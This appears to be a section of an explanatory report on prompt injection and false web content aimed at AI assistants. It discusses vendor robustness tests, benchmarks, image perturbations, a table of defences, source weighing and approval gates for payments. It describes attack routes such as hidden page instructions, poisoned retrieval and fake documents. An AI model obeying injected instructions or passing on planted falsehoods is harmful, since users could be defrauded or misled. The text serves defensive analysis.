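Anthropic tests its browser extension with an attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to be effective. This is much better than replaying a fixed list, but the attacker still starts from known techniques. If the test scenarios were a random sample of what attackers do, zero successes in 129 scenarios would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. They can't be a random sample, because attackers look for whatever the developer did not try. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar caution that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not prove that the model is reliable elsewhere.

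#### Newer models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model at the time on an external test of indirect prompt injection. Anthropic has since replaced both models with version 5.2. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the outside vendor PromptArmor, tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. PromptArmor says that it is the only known benchmark on which attacks against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon have succeeded. The company has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but if the claim is right, scores of zero on the other benchmarks reflected the limits of their attacks as much as the model's resistance.

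#### Pictures are a separate question

The developers' results mostly concern planted instructions and provide little evidence about computed perturbations. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in the browser test, but Jia and colleagues could usually make it describe the wrong subject by altering a photo, without planting any instructions in it.

### Pages that only state a falsehood

Each defence helps against some of the routes to an honest user and does nothing about others.

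| Defence | Computed perturbation | Instruction in a picture | Hidden instruction on a page | Plain false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust encoder | Yes, within its budget | No | No | No |
| Recompression or blur | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Detector such as DE-FIVE | Yes, in non-adaptive tests | Not tested | No | No |
| Labels and training | No | Often | Often | No |
| Confirmation | Only before actions | Only before actions | Only before actions | Only before actions |
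| Link checks | Only bad links | Only bad links | Only bad links | Only bad links |
| Comparison of sources | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often, if good sources exist |

To catch a false helpline number, the assistant has to compare the claim with other sources and decide which of them to trust.

Several of the earlier experiments suggest that models resist false content better when they can compare it with other sources. Models rejected the fake DeBank site when they could also see the real one, false documents misled fewer deep-research reports when they arrived early in the research, and PoisonedRAG succeeded less often when the model read more passages. None of these experiments tested a finished defence against an attacker who knew about it, so they don't show how often a defence would succeed in a product.

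Counting sources is not enough, because copies of a claim are not independent evidence and scammers can easily publish more of them. A system that only counted publishers might treat reports exposing the hot-dog hoax as support for it.

Weighing sources by reputation can fail because false documents can be attributed to prestigious sources, as were those that misled Gemini Deep Research. A safer system would identify publishers by their web domain or verified account and ignore a page's claims about its author. Even this fails when criminals hack a university's website, because the domain is genuine.

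For some questions, one source should outweigh all the others, such as a company's own website for its phone number or a team's roster for who plays on the team. If an assistant gave out helpline numbers only when it found them on the company's official domain, it would correctly give none for Swiggy, which has no customer phone line, however many pages list one. It would also sometimes withhold a correct number because the official page is missing or hard to read. That seems acceptable when a wrong number could lead someone to give their card details to a stranger, but the same rule is probably too strict for opening hours.

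No equivalent rule exists for questions like "Which stock should I buy?" or "What is the best camera?". These questions have no official answer, sellers write much of the material, and a biased recommendation may contain only true facts. The assistant can look for independent reviews and tell the user who wrote the sources, but no single page can settle the question.

The assistant may have no second source to check a picture against. For example, nothing on the web will confirm the total on a receipt that a user photographs. The assistant could compare its answers for the original and a slightly blurred copy, and warn the user if they differ. This doubles the computation needed to read the picture, and an attacker can prepare a perturbation that still works after blurring.

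Assistants can also warn users when they are unsure of an answer. Such warnings helped people spot errors in the consumer experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues. They would soon stop helping if they appeared on nearly every answer, so they also need a low false-alarm rate.

### Whether the problem can be solved

The optimistic view, based on recent progress, is that if attacks succeed rarely enough, most attackers may turn to easier methods and users would hardly notice that the weakness still exists. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and found this more exciting than any of its other test scores. Anthropic reports its largest gains in prompt-injection robustness over Opus 4.8 across coding, computer use and browser use.

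OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Gavish likewise writes that it is not a technical problem that "you 'solve' and move on". New products read new kinds of content and have more tools, so attackers keep getting new openings. Theory also supports this view, since training can make a model less likely to obey injected instructions but can't guarantee that it never will.

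The two views partly describe different attackers. If assistants read a billion random pages a day, 8 per million of them contain an injection, and the models obey one in a thousand of these, then eight injections succeed each day worldwide, many of them harmless pranks. But a criminal who targets one company's agent and can test a thousand versions in advance needs only one that works, so a success rate of one in a thousand may only delay the attack.

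For actions, developers can do better than a low rate of successful attacks. If a program outside the model blocks payments to new recipients until the user approves them, the model can't make such a payment without approval, whatever it has read. This rule depends on correct software and on the user reading the request, but not on the model's judgement. It also makes the assistant less useful, which is the main reason developers don't apply it to every action.

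No comparable rule exists for answers. An assistant that reports what others have written can be wrong whenever they are wrong or lying, and it can't refuse every claim it has not confirmed. Search engines and newspapers have the same problem and have reduced it but not eliminated it. Better models will probably judge sources more accurately, but publishers can use the same models to write more convincing pages.
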